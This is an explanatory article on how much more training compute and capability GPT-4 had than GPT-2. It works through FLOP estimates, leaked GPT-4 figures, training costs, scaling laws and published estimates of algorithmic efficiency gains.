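# How large was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in compute and in capability?

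## What were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and why is the gap between them measured?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019, May 2020 and March 2023. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, and it writes by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the type of neural network that all three models use. OpenAI (2023) describes the series as a single line of research that relies on ever more data and computation. GPT-2 could write a coherent page after a few tries, while GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Forecasters now use the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 as a measure of progress and ask when AI will advance by that much again.

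### How OpenAI makes a GPT model

A GPT model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is split into several. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The vocabulary comes from byte pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pairs into longer tokens.

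The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it uses them in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Pretraining is the main training phase. The computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, so a model that always gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

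Radford and colleagues expected GPT-2 to learn tasks such as translation and summarization during pretraining without being told what they were, because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of them. Their training text included English sentences that quote a French phrase and then give its meaning, and a model must learn some French to predict those sentences well.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. This model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style, so the user has to word the prompt to make a good answer the most likely continuation. In post-training, developers then adapt the base model to follow instructions, reason in steps or use tools. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

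Forecasters measure training by counting its arithmetic operations. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. (Chip makers use FLOPS to mean operations per second, which is a speed.) The totals grow so fast that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The number of OOMs between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so a factor of 3 is about half an OOM and a factor of 100 is two. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, a ratio of 117. The logarithm of 117 is 2.07, so GPT-3 is about two OOMs larger. OOMs make it easy to combine several sources of growth, because you can add them instead of multiplying factors.

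Parameter count is a poor measure of training compute, because compute also depends on how much text the model processes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an example. One of its smaller models, with about 3 billion parameters, took roughly as much compute to pretrain as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model that had only 355 million parameters but processed far more tokens.

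Training compute is worth counting because it can be used to predict a model's loss. The formula relating the two, fitted to a range of training runs, is called a scaling law. It is usually a power law, L(C) = aC^b + c with b negative, so each tenfold increase in compute C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor c by the same proportion.

Brown and colleagues found that the trend from earlier, smaller models held for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which OpenAI's engineers fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began, and the prediction was very close.

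### The three models

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used the name GPT-2 only for the largest. OpenAI soon applied the name to all four, so a result reported for "GPT-2" may come from a model a tenth of the size.

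OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2, out of concern that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November 2019 (ADTmag, *OpenAI Language Model Update*, 2019). That release included the code and the weights (the values of the model's parameters), so anyone can still download GPT-2 and run it.

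GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Brown and colleagues used nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and described their approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of model size, data and length of training. They trained models of eight sizes on 300 billion tokens each and named the one with 175 billion parameters GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, calls GPT-2 and GPT-3 functionally similar and puts their training text at 40 and 570 gigabytes. The 570 figure is too low because it covers only the filtered web crawl, which made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The rest came from an expanded collection of Reddit-linked pages, two sets of books and English-language Wikipedia.

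OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 outsiders could apply to use the model through an API, a service that receives text over the internet and returns a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few customers could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021. By then OpenAI (2021) was also offering an "Instruct Series", versions post-trained to follow instructions, so the name "GPT-3" also came to cover more than the base model in the paper.

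OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. BGR's *OpenAI announces GPT-4, which was powering Bing the whole time* (2023) reported that Microsoft's search engine had already been running on it. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access that day, developers joined a waiting list, and all of OpenAI's developer customers could use the model from July. OpenAI disclosed that it pretrained GPT-4 to predict the next token, on public and licensed data, and then applied RLHF. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety, so any figure for GPT-4's parameters or FLOP is an outsider's estimate.

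| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 | March 2023 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | undisclosed |
| Text it can take in at once | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens (32,768 in a limited version) |
| Form at release | base model | base model | post-trained chatbot |
| Weights published | yes | no | no |

GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3. OpenAI spent six months on post-training GPT-4 before releasing it, so a yearly growth rate calculated from release dates slightly understates the pace of gains in pretraining.

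### Which GPT-4, and in what form?

"GPT-4" refers to a family of models. The March 2023 model is gpt-4-0314, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, also includes versions from June 2023, November 2023, January 2024 and April 2024, as well as GPT-4o from May 2024.

GPT-4 changed substantially after its original release in March 2023. OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, as the "next generation" of GPT-4 and described it as more capable. It could take in 128,000 tokens at once and cost a third as much per input token. Its training data ran to April 2023, while the original's mostly stopped in September 2021. Comparing GPT-2 with the best score ever recorded under the name GPT-4 therefore measures a longer jump than the one that ended in March 2023.

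Researchers can no longer settle such doubts by rerunning the first version of GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI shut it down on 26 March 2026 and scheduled its June 2023 successor to close on 23 October 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model as awaiting shutdown. Any new comparison with the original GPT-4 has to use scores recorded while it was available.

It matters as much that GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out as base models and GPT-4 as a chatbot, because a base model's score depends heavily on how the tester words the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right when Brown and colleagues gave it the bare passage. It got 86% when they first showed it some solved examples laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises, from which it could infer that the answer had to be exactly one word. Tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 may thus understate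 what the models could do, and a comparison with a chatbot that needs no such prompting may count some of the gain in ease of use as a gain in ability.

How much post-training adds depends on the test. In OpenAI's trials, the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from plausible falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained a year earlier as a test run, but the post-trained model was much better. In its report, OpenAI used the post-trained model for the school and professional exams and the base model for the standard research benchmarks, and compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on both. It included no such comparison with GPT-2, so people who want to measure the whole jump have had to combine results from separate tests.

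### Where the unit comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 into a unit of measurement in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. In the first, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he predicted "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump" by the end of 2027. He thought this second jump could well reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

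He split the growth in the models' inputs between 2019 and 2023 into three parts. The first is the physical compute that OpenAI used for training. The second is algorithmic efficiency, meaning better training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. He combined these two into one measure, effective compute, in which a method that needs only a tenth of the compute for the same result counts as a tenfold increase in compute. He called the third part "unhobbling", meaning post-training, prompting and tools that release abilities a base model already has. He extended the trends in effective compute from 2023 to 2027, which gave another increase of about 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude, and inferred that the models would improve by as much as they had before.

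Measuring the jump in compute takes different evidence from measuring the jump in capability. Physical compute can be counted, because a training run uses a definite number of FLOP. OpenAI presumably knows the total for GPT-4, and outsiders such as the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Aschenbrenner used, can try to work it out. Capability has no natural unit. Aschenbrenner expressed it in school ages, from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, and said the comparison was highly imperfect.

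To get from one to the other, he must also assume that multiplying the inputs by the same factor again adds the same amount of new ability. Scaling laws give this some support. Brown and colleagues found that models with lower loss also did better across a broad range of language tasks, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

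But the power law describes loss, and the second jump lowers loss by less than the first. If five OOMs halve the part of the loss above the floor, the next five remove only a quarter of the starting amount. The inference then holds only if that smaller fall in loss improves ability as much as the first did, and ability does not always improve steadily as loss falls. On one task, which asks whether a bet was worth taking when the outcome is already known, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

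Test scores can also fail to show changes that users notice at once. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented with GPT-3 at length in 2020, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that its raw scores on the standard language tests would not have led a reader to expect the range and humour of its writing. He thought the useful next step was to find a way to benchmark that kind of flexibility.

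## How much more computing did GPT-4's training use than GPT-2's?

GPT-4's final training run used roughly 5,000 to 11,000 times as many FLOP as GPT-2's, or 3.7 to 4.0 orders of magnitude more. Both ends of that range put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. They use different figures for GPT-2 because Epoch AI has roughly halved its estimate for that model since Aschenbrenner used it in 2024. OpenAI did not publish one of the numbers needed to calculate GPT-2's total, or any of those needed for GPT-4's, so the comparison involves a fair amount of guesswork.

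### Two ways to count

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, explains two main methods of finding a model's training compute.

Counting operations starts from the model's design. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter and produces the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another 4 FLOP. For a transformer this gives:

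training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The tokens processed include repeats. If a developer takes the model through the same text ten times, the text counts ten times.

Counting hardware starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is usually 30–50% in large training runs. Developers often leave utilisation out of their papers, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

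GPT-3 is the easy case, because OpenAI published both of the numbers that the first formula needs:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI lists GPT-3's training compute at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on 10,000 chips. Brown and colleagues trained it on Nvidia V100s, which each have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At one-third utilisation, 10,000 of them would have taken a little under nine days, so the total is physically plausible.

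### GPT-4: a leak that OpenAI never confirmed

For GPT-4, outsiders depend on secondhand reports. The main one is Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), published that July by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and based on unnamed sources. Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3 and that the model had more than 1 trillion parameters. Most of the article was paywalled, but its contents spread quickly. Longport's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023), a press summary from the next day, relayed figures of 13 trillion training tokens and $63 million for one training run.

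The hardware figures appear in *GPT-4 Tokens*, a set of notes that someone posted online. According to the notes, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32–36%. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. The middle of each range gives:

25,000 chips × 312 trillion FLOP per second × 95 days × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The low and high ends of the ranges give 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That spread is small, so the main doubt is whether the notes are right. SemiAnalysis itself later gave about 20,000 chips for the same 90 to 100 days, but kept a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that total with 20,000 chips would require utilisation of around 42%. At 34%, they would have produced 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

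Epoch AI's own estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. Its entry for GPT-4 in *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a roughly fivefold range. Epoch AI also grades the entry "Speculative", its least certain grade, which has a general error band of a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that band would allow GPT-4 to have used only about twice as much compute as GPT-3. I would not read it as a serious claim about GPT-4, because the narrower interval comes from a calculation for this particular run.

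The agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI also worked from secondhand reports. Statements from Inflection AI, a rival developer, offer a partial check. Inflection wrote that training Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, and it had earlier reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a little above Epoch AI's estimate and well inside its interval. However, Inflection may have relied on the same leak.

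Patel and Wong reported that GPT-4 is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for any given token. An estimate of training compute based on counting operations should therefore include only those active parameters. Counting all 1 trillion parameters over 13 trillion training tokens gives 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the hardware estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For the same number of tokens, the hardware estimate implies about 270 billion active parameters, only about 1.5 times as many as GPT-3 has.

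### GPT-2: how many times did it read its data?

The ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-2's depends directly on how many passes OpenAI made over GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, and that number is missing.

Thomas (2026), a programmer who trained GPT-2-style models at home, assumes about 4 bytes per token in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* At that rate, 40 gigabytes is roughly 10 billion tokens, and one pass through them by the largest GPT-2 would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 10 billion, or 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Each further pass would take the same amount.

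Aschenbrenner took his estimate of 4 × 10^21 FLOP from Epoch AI, which no longer uses it. That estimate corresponds to about 44 passes. Epoch AI's current table lists GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 21 passes. Thomas arrived at about 42 passes, using data from someone else's report on GPT-2, and called the numbers shaky. That is close to Epoch AI's older figure, but both may come from the same guess.

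The hardware does not settle how much compute GPT-2's training used either. Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that OpenAI trained the model on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) rates the TPU v3 at 12% of the speed of Nvidia's later H100, which works out to about 120 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, 32 chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. At 30–50% utilisation they would perform 0.7 to 1.2 × 10^21, less than Epoch AI's current figure. Even at full utilisation they could not have reached Epoch's older figure.

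However, Google's cloud service rented out the TPU v3 in boards of four chips, at $8 an hour per board. If Karpathy's 32 "chips" were boards, OpenAI used 128 chips, and the total rises to between 2.8 and 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which favours the older estimate. I think he more likely meant boards, because of the price, but this rests on one remembered configuration, and I can't rule out 1.9 × 10^21.

Compute comparisons can be badly wrong if they ignore how many times each model passed over its training data. Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google's chatbot Meena took more than 14 times as many FLOP to train as GPT-2. That figure is the product of two others they gave, 1.7 times the capacity and 8.5 times the data, so it is right only if both models made the same number of passes. Epoch AI's current entries for the two models put the ratio at nearly 60.

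### The ratio

The revision to GPT-2 changes the comparison as follows. Both columns use 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

| | GPT-2 at 4 × 10^21 FLOP (older estimate) | GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP (current estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 78 times (1.9 OOMs) | 163 times (2.2 OOMs) |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68 times (1.8 OOMs) | 68 times (1.8 OOMs) |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 5,250 times (3.7 OOMs) | 11,000 times (4.0 OOMs) |
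| GPT-2 to GPT-4, across the 90% interval for GPT-4 | 2,050 to 11,000 times (3.3 to 4.0 OOMs) | 4,300 to 23,000 times (3.6 to 4.4 OOMs) |

The last row accounts only for uncertainty about GPT-4's compute. The difference between the columns reflects uncertainty about GPT-2's compute, which could be larger than the columns show.

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that GPT-4's training used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's, but the figures in his table give 2,000 to 10,000. The table lists GPT-2 at 4 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25. The 3,000 probably comes from rounding. The table gives the increase as about 2 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 1.5 to 2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the smaller sum, 3.5, is a factor of about 3,000. With Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-2, the central estimate of the increase is slightly above his range.

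The revision amounts to 0.3 OOMs, which is small next to a total of about four, but it matters for predicting when compute will have grown by the same factor again. Aschenbrenner puts the long-run growth in frontier training compute at about half an OOM a year, and at that pace 0.3 OOMs takes more than seven months.

### Two similar steps at very different speeds

On the older estimate, the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were almost the same size. But the first took 15 months and the second took 34, so compute grew by about 1.5 OOMs a year during the first step and about 0.65 during the second. On the current estimate, the first step was both bigger and faster. Even counting only to August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, the second step took about 27 months.

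OpenAI also changed how it used the extra compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, it used nearly all of the increase to train a bigger model. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it processed 300 billion tokens, including repeats, compared with an implied 210 to 440 billion for GPT-2. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI used most of the increase to train on more text. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 processed about 43 times as many tokens as GPT-3, with about 1.5 times as many active parameters.

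The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came almost entirely from using more chips, since GPT-3's V100s were barely faster than GPT-2's TPU v3s and both runs probably lasted about a week. OpenAI went from 128 chips, on the board reading, to as many as 10,000. Aschenbrenner calls this an "overhang" because a large cluster was already available, but OpenAI had so far trained its language models on a small fraction of one.

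That move could only happen once. For GPT-4, OpenAI needed a new cluster, and the 68-fold increase breaks down roughly like this:

- 2.5 times as many chips (25,000 instead of 10,000)
- 2.5 times the peak speed per chip
- a run about 11 times as long, if utilisation was the same in both

The longer run accounts for more than half of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, measured in OOMs. This assumes that GPT-3 trained on all 10,000 chips at the same one-third utilisation. If OpenAI used fewer chips, or used them less efficiently, GPT-3's run was longer and more of GPT-4's gain came from the cluster.

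A developer can lengthen a training run from nine days to three months, but it would not want to lengthen it by the same factor again, to nearly three years. Growth in compute after GPT-4 therefore has to come mainly from more and better chips. Aschenbrenner expected about 2 more OOMs of physical compute by the end of 2027, with 3 plausible, well short of the 3.7 to 4.0 between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so his second jump relies on better algorithms for a larger share of the total than the first did.

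### What the runs cost

Karpathy's figures put the cost of GPT-2's training run at about $43,000, based on 32 units running for 168 hours at $8 per unit per hour. The leaked notes put GPT-4's at $63 million, assuming a rental price of $1 per A100 per hour. At that price, 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days would cost $54 million to $60 million, so the notes must include some extra time. OpenAI's bill for a single run thus grew about 1,500-fold, while the compute grew 5,000- to 11,000-fold. Each dollar bought roughly four to eight times as many FLOP in GPT-4's run as in GPT-2's.

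Cottier and colleagues used a different measure, the amortised cost. They estimated what the chips and servers were worth when the run began, then counted only the value they lost during the run, plus the electricity. For GPT-4 this comes to $40 million. They also estimated that buying the whole cluster would have cost $800 million. That figure is a better guide to who could have attempted the run, because a company needed access to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of machines to train GPT-4 for $40 million.

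The amortised figures are rough. The 90% range for models trained on Nvidia-type chips runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, so GPT-4's run could have cost from $12 million to $160 million. Cottier and colleagues also tested their method on OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta reported a running cost of about $2 million, compared with $0.7 million from the amortised method and $1.5 million from an estimate based on rental prices. The amortised method will tend to underestimate costs for a developer that rents its machines, because the rent includes the owner's profit.

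Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the whole project, including experiments, cost $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Spending rose 22-fold while compute rose 68-fold, so each dollar bought about three times as much compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, extra spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest. Better chips are part of the reason computing became cheaper. When the A100 came out, it had 2.5 times the V100's peak speed at about 1.3 times the price.

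These sums leave out salaries. Cottier and colleagues found that, counting equity as pay, research staff made up 29–49% of total development cost in the four projects they examined. They counted 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4.

### What the FLOP totals leave out

Epoch AI's totals cover the final pretraining run. Epoch records fine-tuning separately, so the 2.1 × 10^25 figure excludes the reinforcement learning that turned GPT-4 into a chatbot.

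Compute figures for a final training run also leave out earlier experiments. Developers train small versions to test ideas, abandon some large runs and evaluate the results, all of which takes computing. From a handful of cases, Cottier and colleagues estimate that a project's total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. OpenAI's seven smaller versions of GPT-3 together took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the main model, and that is a minimum because it includes no failed runs. The developers of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, used about 63% of their compute on smaller models. Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at about twice that of its largest run.

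If OpenAI's overhead was the same for GPT-2 and GPT-4, it cancels out of the ratio, but there is no particular reason to think it was. If it was at opposite extremes, 1.2 for one model and 4 for the other, the ratio would change by a factor of 3.3 in either direction, or half an OOM. This uncertainty is larger than the revision to the GPT-2 figure, and only OpenAI could resolve it.

According to the leaked notes, GPT-4's low utilisation was partly due to a very large number of failures during the final run, after which OpenAI had to restart from a saved copy. The hardware formula uses this lower utilisation, so its FLOP total leaves out the lost work, even though OpenAI had to pay for the chips while they did it. Neither formula counts the computing needed to collect, filter and deduplicate trillions of tokens before training starts.

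The ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-2's also depends on how FLOP are counted. Chips can store numbers with more or fewer bits, and they calculate faster when the numbers are shorter. For example, SemiAnalysis says a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 99 × 10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 198 × 10^18 on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for this. It treats 32-bit numbers as typical of models trained before 2019, and the leaked speeds for GPT-4 are 16-bit. If GPT-2 used 32-bit numbers, weighting each operation by the length of its numbers would halve the ratio. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 in the TPU's own 16-bit format, no correction is needed.

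Finally, a FLOP total doesn't measure how well the developer used the computing. By a rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published three years after GPT-2's release, a developer with a fixed compute budget does best to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which would have been 30 billion for GPT-2. The estimates above imply that OpenAI trained it on 7 to 15 times as many, counting repeats. As Thomas points out, extra passes still improve a model, but by less than if the developer used the same computing to train a larger one.

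## How is the gain from better algorithms estimated?

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, researchers also learned to get more out of each FLOP. They express this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which puts it on the same scale as physical compute. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f.

For example, if the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0 and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is a factor of 4, or 0.6 OOMs. A developer who uses the full 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to produce an equally good model.

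The last step assumes that f is the same at both scales, and often it isn't. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated f for DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They found that f was 1.75 for a model on GPT-2's scale and 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

### Image recognition: racing to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure f is to train old and new models to the same score. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for programs that label photographs in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained newer open-source designs and counted the FLOP each needed to match that score.

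The most efficient of them, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half the FLOP per pass. Over seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, a drop of 0.23 OOMs a year.

The measured gain depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The yearly rate would drop only slightly, to 0.21 OOMs.

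The estimated gain depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a little extra compute, so new methods look only slightly better. If it is hard, the old method may need a huge amount. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to get 60% of first guesses right halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to get 88% right halved every three weeks.

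Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to a large collection of published models to get one rate that did not depend on a target. The formula predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The year term measures the improvement that compute and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for extra labour and capital.

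Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute needs halved every 9 months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or 0.40 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner used both image-recognition work and the language-model estimate to put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about half an OOM a year.

### Language models: fitting a scaling law with a calendar in it

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University applied the same idea to language models. They collected over 400 models with scores on at least one of three standard test texts. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text.

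The scores are perplexities, defined as e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ho and colleagues also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters N and training text size D, which left 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then kept at most three from any one paper, so that a few papers with many models would not dominate the result.

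They started from a scaling law that DeepMind had fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Ho and colleagues left E out of their preferred version because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

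They then replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow over time even when the actual numbers stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))
D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are yearly growth rates. If b is 0.9, training on a given amount of text improves a model as much as training on 2.5 times as much text would have a year earlier. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

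Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing model's score, then repeating this for every model. The chosen version's predictions matched the held-out scores well, with an R² of about 0.91. In that version, a is about 0.06 and b is about 0.90, so compute needs halve every 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. When they refitted it to 100 resampled versions of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

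A halving time of T months means 12/T halvings a year, each worth 0.301 OOMs. The median is therefore 0.43 OOMs a year, a factor of 2.7. The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.80 OOMs a year, or factors of 1.8 to 6.3.

The sum a + b is much more reliable than either part. Neither a nor b is statistically different from zero, and in the resampled fits one tends to be high when the other is low. The point estimates suggest that almost all the progress came from better use of data, but the fit is too uncertain to establish this. The fit also cannot separate better data from better ways of using it, so "algorithmic" progress here includes cleaner training text.

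The overall rate changed little under several checks. Correcting for different tokenizers gave 8.0 months, adding the floor back in gave 8.8, and modelling the similarity between models from the same paper gave 8.1. The rate was more sensitive to the treatment of repeated passes over the training text. The median fell to 3.5 months when Ho and colleagues dropped models whose number of passes was unknown, and was 9.1 months when they assumed a single pass for those models.

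GPT-2 is also hard to compare with other models in this dataset because OpenAI left Wikipedia out of its training text, and two of the three tests consist of Wikipedia articles. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix of a small GPT-3-style model cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Some of the apparent progress after GPT-2 may therefore come from training on text closer to the tests. Ho and colleagues expected this to affect only a small number of models.

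The 8.4-month figure comes from the March 2024 preprint, the version Aschenbrenner could have read. The version published that December has a faster central estimate for the preferred formula and a much wider interval when it pools the formulas.

| Estimate | Subject | Halving time in months | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | images | 16 | 0.23 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | images | 9 (95% interval 4 to 25) | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.90) |
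| Ho and colleagues, preprint | text | 8.4 (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
| Ho and colleagues, published, preferred formula | text | 6.1 (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) | 0.59 (0.32 to 1.1) |
| Ho and colleagues, published, formulas pooled | text | 7.5 (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5) | 0.48 (0.16 to 2.1) |

Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 times. A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured individual improvements by experiment and found much slower progress for small models.

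### Better methods and bigger runs arrived together

Language models became larger and better designed in the same years, so the fit can separate the two effects only because models published at about the same time differ in size. If every developer had scaled up in step, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from size. Ho and colleagues listed this reliance on differences in size among their limitations.

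Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that these differences in size can mislead. The formula assumes that everyone who publishes on the same date has equally good algorithms, but some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and they choose how much compute to use with some idea of how good their algorithms are.

The estimate can be too low or too high. If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit attributes some of their skill to size, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If laboratories with better algorithms choose smaller runs because they can win without large ones, the fit underestimates the effect of size. It then attributes some of the gain from scaling to the passage of time, which the formula treats as algorithmic progress, so the estimate is too high. Whitfill thought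 the direction of the error was hard to know in advance.

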